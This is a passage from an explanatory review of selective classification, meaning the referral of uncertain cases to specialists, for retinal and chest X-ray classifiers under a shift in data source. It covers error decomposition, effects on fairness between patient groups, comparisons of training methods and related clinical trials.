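- Equal access to shifted data. If the new rule uses unlabelled images from the new site, the baseline should at least get a cutoff set on the same images. If it uses labels, its rival should be a boundary tuned on those labels.
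- Separate tuning and test cases. Cattelan and Silva also kept the corrupted copies of their tuning photographs out of the test set. In their chest X-ray data, Srivastava and colleagues kept all images of one patient on the same side of the split.
- Several training runs, and significance tests corrected for the number of comparisons.
- The in-domain cost. Srivastava and colleagues found that one setting of importance weighting, a training method, greatly improved referral on Indian photographs and markedly worsened it on American ones.
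- The result at the referral rate the clinic will use. With errors in places 1 and 10, the ten-case model has an error rate of 25% at 40% coverage and 17% at 60%. With errors in places 5 and 6, the figures are 0% and 33%, so the better ordering depends on the workload.

Access to shifted data can matter a great deal even if the network never trains on it. Band and colleagues had 733 labelled Indian photographs for validation. They repeated these to match the number of American ones (10,906), then chose training settings by the area under the accuracy referral curve on the combined set. Tuning this way noticeably improved referral on the Indian test photographs. They argue that researchers should state whether they tuned on shifted data, because papers often change this assumption without saying so.

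Training runs and patients are separate sources of uncertainty. Srivastava and colleagues trained each model six times and compared the averages with t-tests to see whether a difference persists when the models are retrained. Someone who already has one fixed network needs to know whether the difference would hold for other patients. They can resample the test patients with replacement, apply both rules to each resample, and look at the spread of the difference. The spread across ensembles can also understate the variation from training if the ensembles share networks. Band and colleagues drew each ensemble's three networks from the same six, so two ensembles share one and a half members on average and their results vary less than those of independent ensembles would.

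Srivastava and colleagues did not correct their tests for multiple comparisons. Their main table compares two successful methods with eight others on four measures, which makes 64 comparisons. If none of the differences were real, about three would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The Holm correction guards against this by sorting the m p-values and requiring the smallest to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails.

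Traub and colleagues applied this correction, but they treated 500 resamples of the same test data as separate observations. With enough resamples, even a trivial difference would become statistically significant. Their tests are good evidence that the rankings are stable on those test sets, but weaker evidence that one score would beat another on new data.

### Where the remaining errors come from

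A gap between the referral curve and the ideal does not always mean that the rule is bad. Rabanser and Papernot, in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, attribute the gap to five sources:

- unavoidable uncertainty, where the image does not determine the label;
- approximation error, where the model gives a worse answer than the image allows;
- ranking error, where the confidence score retains the wrong cases;
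- sampling noise from a finite test set;
- imperfect training and distribution shift.

The first three are the most useful for choosing a remedy. Let q(x) be the probability that the model's answer for case x is right, and m(x) the same probability for the best possible answer. At a given coverage, let A be the cases the model retains and A* an equal number of cases with the highest q. Then

error rate on A = E[1 − m | A*] + E[m − q | A*] + (E[q | A*] − E[q | A])

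The terms on the right are unavoidable uncertainty, approximation error and ranking error. This version differs from the one Rabanser and Papernot published, which averages the first two terms over A and sets approximation error to zero whenever the model predicts the positive class, however wrong that prediction is. Measuring the loss against the best answer instead fits their verbal description and makes the three terms add up exactly.

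In the earlier example of a camera that adds 1.5 to every logit, with equal prevalence, the error rate without referral is 22%. Of this, 16 percentage points are unavoidable and 6 are approximation error from the misplaced boundary. There is no ranking error because the model retains every case. When ordinary referral removes half the cases, the error rate is 8.3%, of which 4.0 points are unavoidable and 4.3 come from ranking. The approximation error is now zero because the ideal selection avoids all the cases that the misplaced boundary affects. Split referral cuts the ranking error to about 1.5 points, and recentring removes it.

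The shift needs no separate term here, because the probabilities are those at the new site and the other terms already include the camera's effect.

The example also shows why a referral rule often cannot reach a normalised area of 0. With the old camera, the model's probabilities are exactly right and no referral rule could do better, but the normalised area is about 0.28. This is because the ideal ordering assumes that someone could tell in advance which ambiguous cases the model will get wrong. A normalised area well above 0 therefore does not prove that a better rule exists, and a new rule should be judged by its improvement on the baseline.

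Nobody knows q and m exactly. Labels from several specialists give an idea of the unavoidable part, and training a stronger model can reveal approximation error. For ranking error, Rabanser and Papernot suggest training a second model to predict whether the first is right. If it identifies errors better than the original confidence score does, the ranking can still be improved. For a two-class model, a simple version is to fit a predictor of correctness from the signed logit on some labelled cases from the new site and test it on others. If errors are concentrated among high positive logits, this predictor will find errors that entropy misses.

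Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms can affect one another, since a stronger model often ranks its errors better too. Their analysis also counts all errors equally, so it would need extending before a clinic could use it to weigh missed disease against false alarms.

### Gains that leave some patients worse off

An improvement in average accuracy can hide a growing gap between groups of patients. Jones and colleagues divided each of their five datasets by the correct label and by a misleading feature, such as a chest tube in X-rays, then tracked the group with the lowest accuracy before referral. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, that group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. In the chest X-rays, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. In MultiNLI, a language dataset, abstaining on half the cases raised the group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but raised the next-worst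 group's from 77% to 95%.

Jones and colleagues judge whether referral treats a group unfairly by comparing the system with a group-agnostic reference. At each cutoff, the reference keeps the same number of correct and wrong predictions as the system, but picks them at random from all the correct and all the wrong predictions the model made before referral. Its overall accuracy is therefore the same, but its accuracy within a group may differ.

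For example, suppose a model is right for 810 of 900 patients in a large group and 60 of 100 in a small one. After referring half of all patients, it retains 460 correct and 8 wrong answers in the large group, and 20 correct and 12 wrong in the small one. Overall accuracy rises from 87% to 96%, but accuracy in the small group rises only from 60% to 63%, and the gap between the groups widens from 30 to 36 percentage points. The reference would retain about 33 correct and 6 wrong answers in the small group, an accuracy of 84%.

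In all five datasets, the worst group did substantially worse than under the reference. The distribution of margins partly explains this. A margin is the confidence score, with a minus sign when the answer is wrong. If a group's margins follow a symmetric bell curve, referral raises the group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below 50%. Jones and colleagues also prove that if two groups have the same bell-shaped distribution but one is shifted towards errors, the shifted group never does better than under the reference. The chest X-ray margins came close to this pattern.

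Their remedy was to train the model to minimize loss in the worst group. Referral then improved accuracy in every group, though small gaps to the reference remained in the X-rays and one other dataset. This remedy requires retraining and group labels for the training data, so a developer with a fixed model can't use it. That developer can still measure accuracy and coverage for each group in the labelled test sample, and reject a rule that improves the average but makes results worse for patients the model already served badly. Coverage matters too, because a group that the model nearly always refers benefits little from automated screening and may wait longer for a diagnosis.

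## What the retinal and chest X-ray experiments found

Srivastava and colleagues compared split referral with ordinary referral and with eight methods that change how the network is trained. Only one of the eight did better than split referral on images from a new source, and on chest X-rays the difference was about 0.002.

### The ten-method comparison

The retinal experiments used the same American and Indian photograph collections as Band and colleagues. The chest X-ray experiments trained models on 191,027 images from CheXpert and tested them on 22,325 from ChestX-ray14, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The X-ray models made a separate two-class decision for each of five conditions.

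Every method started from the same vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, already trained to classify everyday photographs. Srivastava and colleagues trained each version six times and chose its settings by AUROC on in-domain images. No method used labels from the new source. Split referral needed only the unlabelled test images, while six of the retraining methods also trained on unlabelled images from the new source (733 Indian retinal photographs or 89,795 X-rays).

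The table gives areas under the referral curve for referral rates from 0% to 95%. The last column shows the AUROC area on the American photographs, where any drop in in-domain performance would appear.

| Method | APTOS, AUROC | APTOS, accuracy | ChestX-ray14, AUROC | ChestX-ray14, balanced accuracy | EyePACS, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 0.868 | 0.917 | 0.836 | 0.754 | 0.931 |
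| Same network, split referral | 0.964 | 0.944 | 0.880 | 0.844 | 0.929 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.870 | 0.930 | 0.827 | 0.735 | 0.936 |
| One-sided prediction | 0.805 | 0.891 | 0.804 | 0.710 | 0.939 |
| Contrastive pretraining (SimCLR) | 0.827 | 0.904 | 0.825 | 0.760 | 0.940 |
| Masked pretraining (SimMIM) | 0.858 | 0.924 | 0.823 | 0.736 | 0.929 |
| Masked pretraining (MAE) | 0.879 | 0.921 | 0.780 | 0.694 | 0.922 |
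| Domain-adversarial training | 0.979 | 0.960 | 0.882 | 0.846 | 0.900 |
| Importance weighting | 0.851 | 0.915 | 0.822 | 0.761 | 0.921 |
| Adversarial training and weighting | 0.907 | 0.930 | 0.817 | 0.746 | 0.921 |

The ordinary network had an error rate of 12.2% on the Indian photographs without referral. Averaged over all referral rates, ordinary referral reduced this to 8.3% and split referral to 5.6%. Domain-adversarial training reached 4.0%. Split referral and adversarial training were the only methods whose curves never fell on either kind of image.

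The network that performed best with referral did not stand out without it. When the nine networks answered every case on the Indian photographs, their AUROCs were all between 0.946 and 0.961. Monte Carlo dropout had the highest AUROC, but its area under the AUROC referral curve was only 0.870. Adversarial training had an AUROC of 0.949, slightly below that of the ordinary network.

Split referral performs about as well as ordinary referral in-domain. Its AUROC area was 0.9285 on the American photographs, compared with 0.9305 for ordinary referral, and it was slightly better than ordinary referral on CheXpert. Adversarial training lowered the area on the American photographs to 0.8998. A hospital could avoid this loss by keeping the original network for patients like those in the training data, but it would then have to maintain two networks.

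### Why most of the retrained networks failed

Contrastive pretraining uses images without labels. The network learns to give two altered copies of one image similar features and different images different features. The task doesn't favour signs of disease, so the network can succeed by using overall contrast or resolution, which also differ between cameras. Srivastava and colleagues measured this by training a simple classifier to tell American from Indian photographs using two summary features. Its accuracy rose from 63% before contrastive pretraining to 74% after it.

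The order of training may also contribute. In the standard procedure, the network then trains on labelled in-domain images, which can undo what it learned from the new images. When Srivastava and colleagues trained for both tasks at once, referral still failed on the retinal photographs, but the failure largely disappeared on the chest X-rays. Split referral and adversarial training still did better on both datasets.

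In masked pretraining, the network reconstructs hidden patches of an image, which could help it learn small local details such as damaged blood vessels. Neither version of masked pretraining fixed referral, however. One-sided prediction trains a separate classifier for each label and refers a case when even the highest output is low. It had the lowest AUROC area on the retinal photographs.

Domain-adversarial training attacks the difference between the sources directly:

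1. The network turns each image into features.
2. A diagnosis layer learns to predict disease from these features, using labelled in-domain images.
3. A domain predictor learns to tell from the same features which source the image came from.
4. The training signal from the domain predictor reaches the network with its sign reversed, so the network learns features that make the source harder to identify.

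In the simulation described earlier, this makes the classifier use only the feature that separates the classes, not the one that separates the domains. On the Indian photographs, it somewhat shortened the long tail of healthy patients with high logits. It also cut calibration error from 0.104 to 0.039.

The method assumes that signs of disease are independent of the features that distinguish the sources. A difference in prevalence between the sources violates this assumption, because signs of disease are then more common in one of them. A network that removed every difference between the sources would then have to discard some diagnostic information. There was little sign of this loss on the X-rays, where AUROC without referral was 0.824 with adversarial training and 0.823 without it.

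Importance weighting weights the training images by the density ratio described for setting cutoffs, so a few unusual images with very large weights can also dominate what the network learns. The method's results depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. At the default rate, the method failed on the Indian photographs. At a tenth of that rate, referral on those photographs improved greatly, although the AUROC curve for weighting alone still fell at some points. However, referral on the American photographs became much worse, so a developer who chose the learning rate by in-domain referral would have rejected the lower rate.

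Split referral leaves calibration error unchanged, at 0.104 on the retinal photographs and 0.205 on the X-rays. For consolidation, a lung condition, split referral had a higher AUROC area than adversarial training (0.864 against 0.844) despite its higher calibration error (0.31 against 0.26). A hospital that shows patients or doctors the predicted probabilities would still have to recalibrate them.

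### Five chest conditions

The average over the five conditions hides large differences between them. Atelectasis is collapsed lung tissue, consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material, and cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart.

| Condition | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, split | AUROC, adversarial | Balanced accuracy, ordinary | Balanced accuracy, split | Balanced accuracy, adversarial |
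|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 0.750 | 0.864 | 0.844 | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.805 |
| Edema | 0.909 | 0.934 | 0.957 | 0.744 | 0.911 | 0.931 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.877 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.834 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Atelectasis | 0.776 | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.730 | 0.765 | 0.767 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.869 | 0.881 | 0.889 | 0.802 | 0.826 | 0.840 |

Split referral helped most for consolidation, edema and effusion, the three conditions in which ordinary referral curves fell. For consolidation, the curves began to fall at a referral rate of about 25%. For atelectasis and cardiomegaly, few methods failed badly and no method was clearly best. Contrastive pretraining had the highest AUROC area for atelectasis, and Monte Carlo dropout had the highest for cardiomegaly.

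The gains in balanced accuracy may overstate the benefit to patients. If most disease predictions lie close to the decision boundary, ordinary referral sends nearly all of them to specialists. Balanced accuracy among the remaining cases then falls towards 50%, its value when all retained predictions are of one class, even though the referred patients would still get a specialist's diagnosis. Split referral avoids this fall by always keeping some disease predictions, but many of those may be wrong when disease is rare. Without referral, the ordinary network's average precision on these X-rays, a summary of precision over all decision thresholds, was only 0.27.

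A change in prevalence alone is unlikely to explain why split referral did better. In the earlier example with normally distributed logits, when prevalence falls to 10% and half the cases go to specialists, split referral is worse than ordinary referral even on balanced accuracy (93% versus 96%). The X-ray logits had probably shifted as well.

### How far the result can be trusted

Some of the same researchers had proposed split referral in *Avoiding Catastrophic Referral Failures In Medical Images Under Domain Shift*, so their comparison is not an independent replication. It covers two pairs of datasets and tests transfer in one direction for each. The lack of correction for multiple comparisons matters most for accuracy on the retinal photographs, where split referral scored 0.944 and the best of the unsuccessful methods scored 0.930. The gaps on the other three measures were much larger.

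The chest X-rays are weaker evidence than the retinal photographs for several reasons:

- Software extracted the labels for the CheXpert training images and for ChestX-ray14 from radiologists' reports, using a different method for each collection. Some apparent errors by the model may therefore be errors in the labels.
- The comparison mixes a change in the images with the large fall in prevalence described earlier.
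- An X-ray counted as negative for a condition only if it showed none of the five conditions. A hospital would also have to tell, say, edema from effusion in patients who have only one of them.
- The original training and test parts of ChestX-ray14 differed enough in their referral curves that Srivastava and colleagues divided the images again. Even images from one source can be too varied for a single check.

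The areas also include referral rates that are too high for most clinics. About a quarter of each area comes from rates above 70%, where ordinary referral failed most severely, so a clinic that refers 20% of its patients should expect a smaller benefit than the table shows.

### RETFound within one dataset and across two

Mardhani's classifier on RETFound features used a method that raises uncertainty for features unlike those in the training data. On APTOS, it missed only 3 of 154 diseased patients before referral, and referral removed all 3 misses.

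Mardhani had also selected this version of the classifier for its high sensitivity. After referral, 129 diseased patients were left for the classifier to assess. Even with no misses among them, the 95% upper bound on the share missed is 2.3%.

On DDR, the classifier's sensitivity fell from 98% to 27%. Referring 20% of cases removed 37% of the diseased patients the classifier had correctly detected but only 16% of those it had missed, less than the 20% expected from random referral. Sensitivity among the cases not referred therefore dropped further, to 22%.

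Mardhani also checked whether simply lowering the decision threshold would prevent missed disease. With a classifier trained on DDR, a threshold of 3% left no false negatives but produced 928 false positives among 1,034 healthy patients, and would have sent 94% of all patients to a specialist. Even at a threshold of 1%, the classifier trained on APTOS missed 10 diseased patients and wrongly flagged 1,018 healthy ones. A count of missed cases is therefore hard to interpret without the number of patients sent to specialists.

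Most errors in the transfer from APTOS to DDR were missed disease, unlike the confident false positives that Srivastava and colleagues found on APTOS.

### Later tests on chest X-rays

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, November 2026) provides independent evidence for ranking cases within a predicted class. The researchers trained two networks on ChestX-ray14 and tested them on 720 X-rays from Stanford and 3,000 from Hanoi. Groups of three or five radiologists agreed on the labels for the test images, so these labels are more reliable than those extracted from reports.

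Chapagai and colleagues measured confidence as the distance between a case's logit and the logit of the decision threshold. Keeping only the more confident half of the positive predictions lowered the share of false positives by 6 to 14 percentage points at every site, including the original one. Split referral also keeps only that half of the positive predictions when the referral rate is 50%. Among negative predictions, correct ones also tended to lie further from the threshold than missed findings. They did not test a rule that refers cases from both predicted classes, but their results support split referral's assumption that confidence is informative within each class.

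Confidence still helped only modestly in identifying wrong predictions. In Hanoi, 57% of the convolutional network's positive predictions were wrong, as were 42% of the more confident half.

The same study shows why a developer should check the decision boundary before changing the referral rule. The convolutional network's sensitivity for edema fell from 42% at the NIH to 0.8% at Stanford, where it detected one of 121 patients with edema despite an AUROC of 0.83. Referring an equal share of positive and negative predictions would leave most of the missed patients unreferred, because nearly all patients with edema are among the negative predictions. Moving the threshold would help much more, and Chapagai and colleagues recommend retuning it on a local sample. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* similarly reports that a network trained on ChestX-ray14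 had a sensitivity of 0.1% on MIMIC-CXR.

Chapagai and colleagues also asked whether heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an X-ray that contributed most to a prediction, could identify errors that confidence missed. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and added this measure to an error detector fitted at the NIH. The measure improved detection negligibly at best. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, it made detection worse, because the relation between the heatmap and correctness had reversed. A referral signal that needs labels to set its weight can therefore fail at a new hospital even when the measurement still works.

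Some newer models give a diagnosis in words without a confidence score, so a hospital cannot rank their individual answers. In *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined three such models on X-rays from three institutions in the United States and Spain. They used up to 200 local labels to estimate how often each kind of answer, such as "edema present", agreed with the institution's labels. A hospital could use these estimates to refer the least reliable kinds of answer.

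Simple estimates worked best. Combining local counts with an average from other institutions gave a Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probability) of 0.0853, and a model fitted to the local labels alone scored 0.0855. Automatically choosing among seven methods was worse, at 0.1083. The 95% intervals for the later number of correct answers contained the actual number only 87% of the time, and less often at the hardest institution. Two hundred labels can therefore suggest which answers to refer, but a hospital should allow a wider margin of error than these intervals give.

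### Later tests on retinal photographs

In *RetinaGuard*, Sulman, Saeed and colleagues (2026) trained RETFound to recognise many eye diseases and added a second model to predict when RETFound's answer is unsafe. An answer is unsafe if it gets the overall normal-or-abnormal decision wrong or misses any disease. The second model combines confidence, repeated predictions with dropout, image quality and disagreement with another network. They chose a cutoff on labelled in-domain cases, aiming to keep unsafe automated answers below 5% of all cases, with referred cases counted in the total.

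The system answered 37.7% of in-domain photographs, and unsafe answers made up 5.5% of all cases. Sulman and colleagues then applied it without retraining to ODIR-5K, a collection from other patients and cameras. AUROC for separating normal from abnormal photographs fell from 0.974 to 0.663. The system referred 87.4% of the ODIR-5K photographs, but unsafe answers still made up 6.8% of all cases, which was more than half of the answers it gave.

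The ODIR-5K labels come from diagnostic keywords and contain errors, which probably makes the failure look worse than it was. But the predicted risk also ranked the classifier's mistakes poorly, with an AUROC of 0.558 compared with 0.766 in-domain. The sharp rise in the referral rate showed that something had changed, but the answers on cases that were not referred were still unsafe.

A separate image-quality check was more useful against damaged photographs. Severe artificial blur raised the share of unsafe answers from 36% to 72%, but the average predicted risk fell from 0.36 to 0.13. The check measures properties such as sharpness and brightness and refers unusual photographs before the system makes a diagnosis. Across several kinds of damage, it lowered the highest rate of unsafe automated answers from 53% to 28% of all cases. Most of the remaining unsafe answers came from severe loss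 of contrast, which the check only partly detected.

*Beyond Accuracy: Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification in Retinal Disease Screening* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty measures on more than 242,000 photographs from 32 datasets. The study pooled the datasets, so its results do not isolate the effect of moving to a new site. It also kept the main networks fixed and trained only a final layer, which may limit performance.

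No measure worked best for every disease and network. The spread of predictions across an ensemble was worse at ranking errors than the top probability in all nine combinations. The ensemble's five members shared fixed features, which limited how much they could disagree. For diabetic retinopathy, no measure let a model answer more than 6% of cases with an error rate of 5%.

Test-time augmentation, which averages predictions over altered copies of an image and needs no retraining, had mixed results. Jebeli and colleagues used 20 copies per image and ranked cases by the spread of the predictions. For age-related macular degeneration, another cause of vision loss, this raised the share of cases one network could diagnose without referral at a 5% error rate from 4.7% to 57.3%. For diabetic retinopathy, it worsened the same network's area under the risk-coverage curve from 0.167 to 0.184. Part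 of the improvement for macular degeneration came from better predictions, since averaging changes the diagnoses as well as the order of referral.

### Clinical trials

*An AI-Based OCT System to Detect Diabetic Macular Edema* reports a 2026 trial in diabetic eye screening of a system that can label a scan "uncertain". The system looks for swelling in the central retina using optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images the retina in cross-section. Screening with photographs alone sends many patients without this swelling to specialist clinics.

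HealthDay's *AI OCT based system noninferior for diabetic macular edema detection* (2026) reports that, before the trial, the system ran on scans from 603 patients without affecting their care. Ophthalmology 360's *AI-OCT reduces false-positive referrals for diabetic macular edema* reports that it detected the edema in 98.8% of patients who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. It marked 7.2% of scans as ungradable and 4.4% as uncertain. The trial then randomised 276 patients with suspected edema to standard referral or to referral based on both the photographs and the AI scan results. Adding the AI substantially reduced unnecessary referrals, and doctors found no cases among the patients in the AI group who were not referred.

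The trial supports using the whole screening procedure, but it does not show how much the "uncertain" category contributed. All its patients came from one regional screening programme, so it does not test how a cutoff performs when moved to another programme.

*Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* describes a trial of software that moved suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the radiologists' reading queue. The trial randomised working days to this AI triage or routine care and measured the time to a lung cancer diagnosis. It tested whether patients with likely disease get a faster diagnosis, whereas selective classification determines which patients need a human diagnosis at all.

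Much larger trials are under way in breast screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, lists randomised trials that had enrolled participants but not yet reported results, covering 400,000 women in the United States, 150,000 in Norway and 8,000 in Czechia, among others. It recommends that each programme test an AI system on its own patients and equipment before using it, monitor detection and recall against limits agreed in advance, and retest it when the supplier releases a new version.
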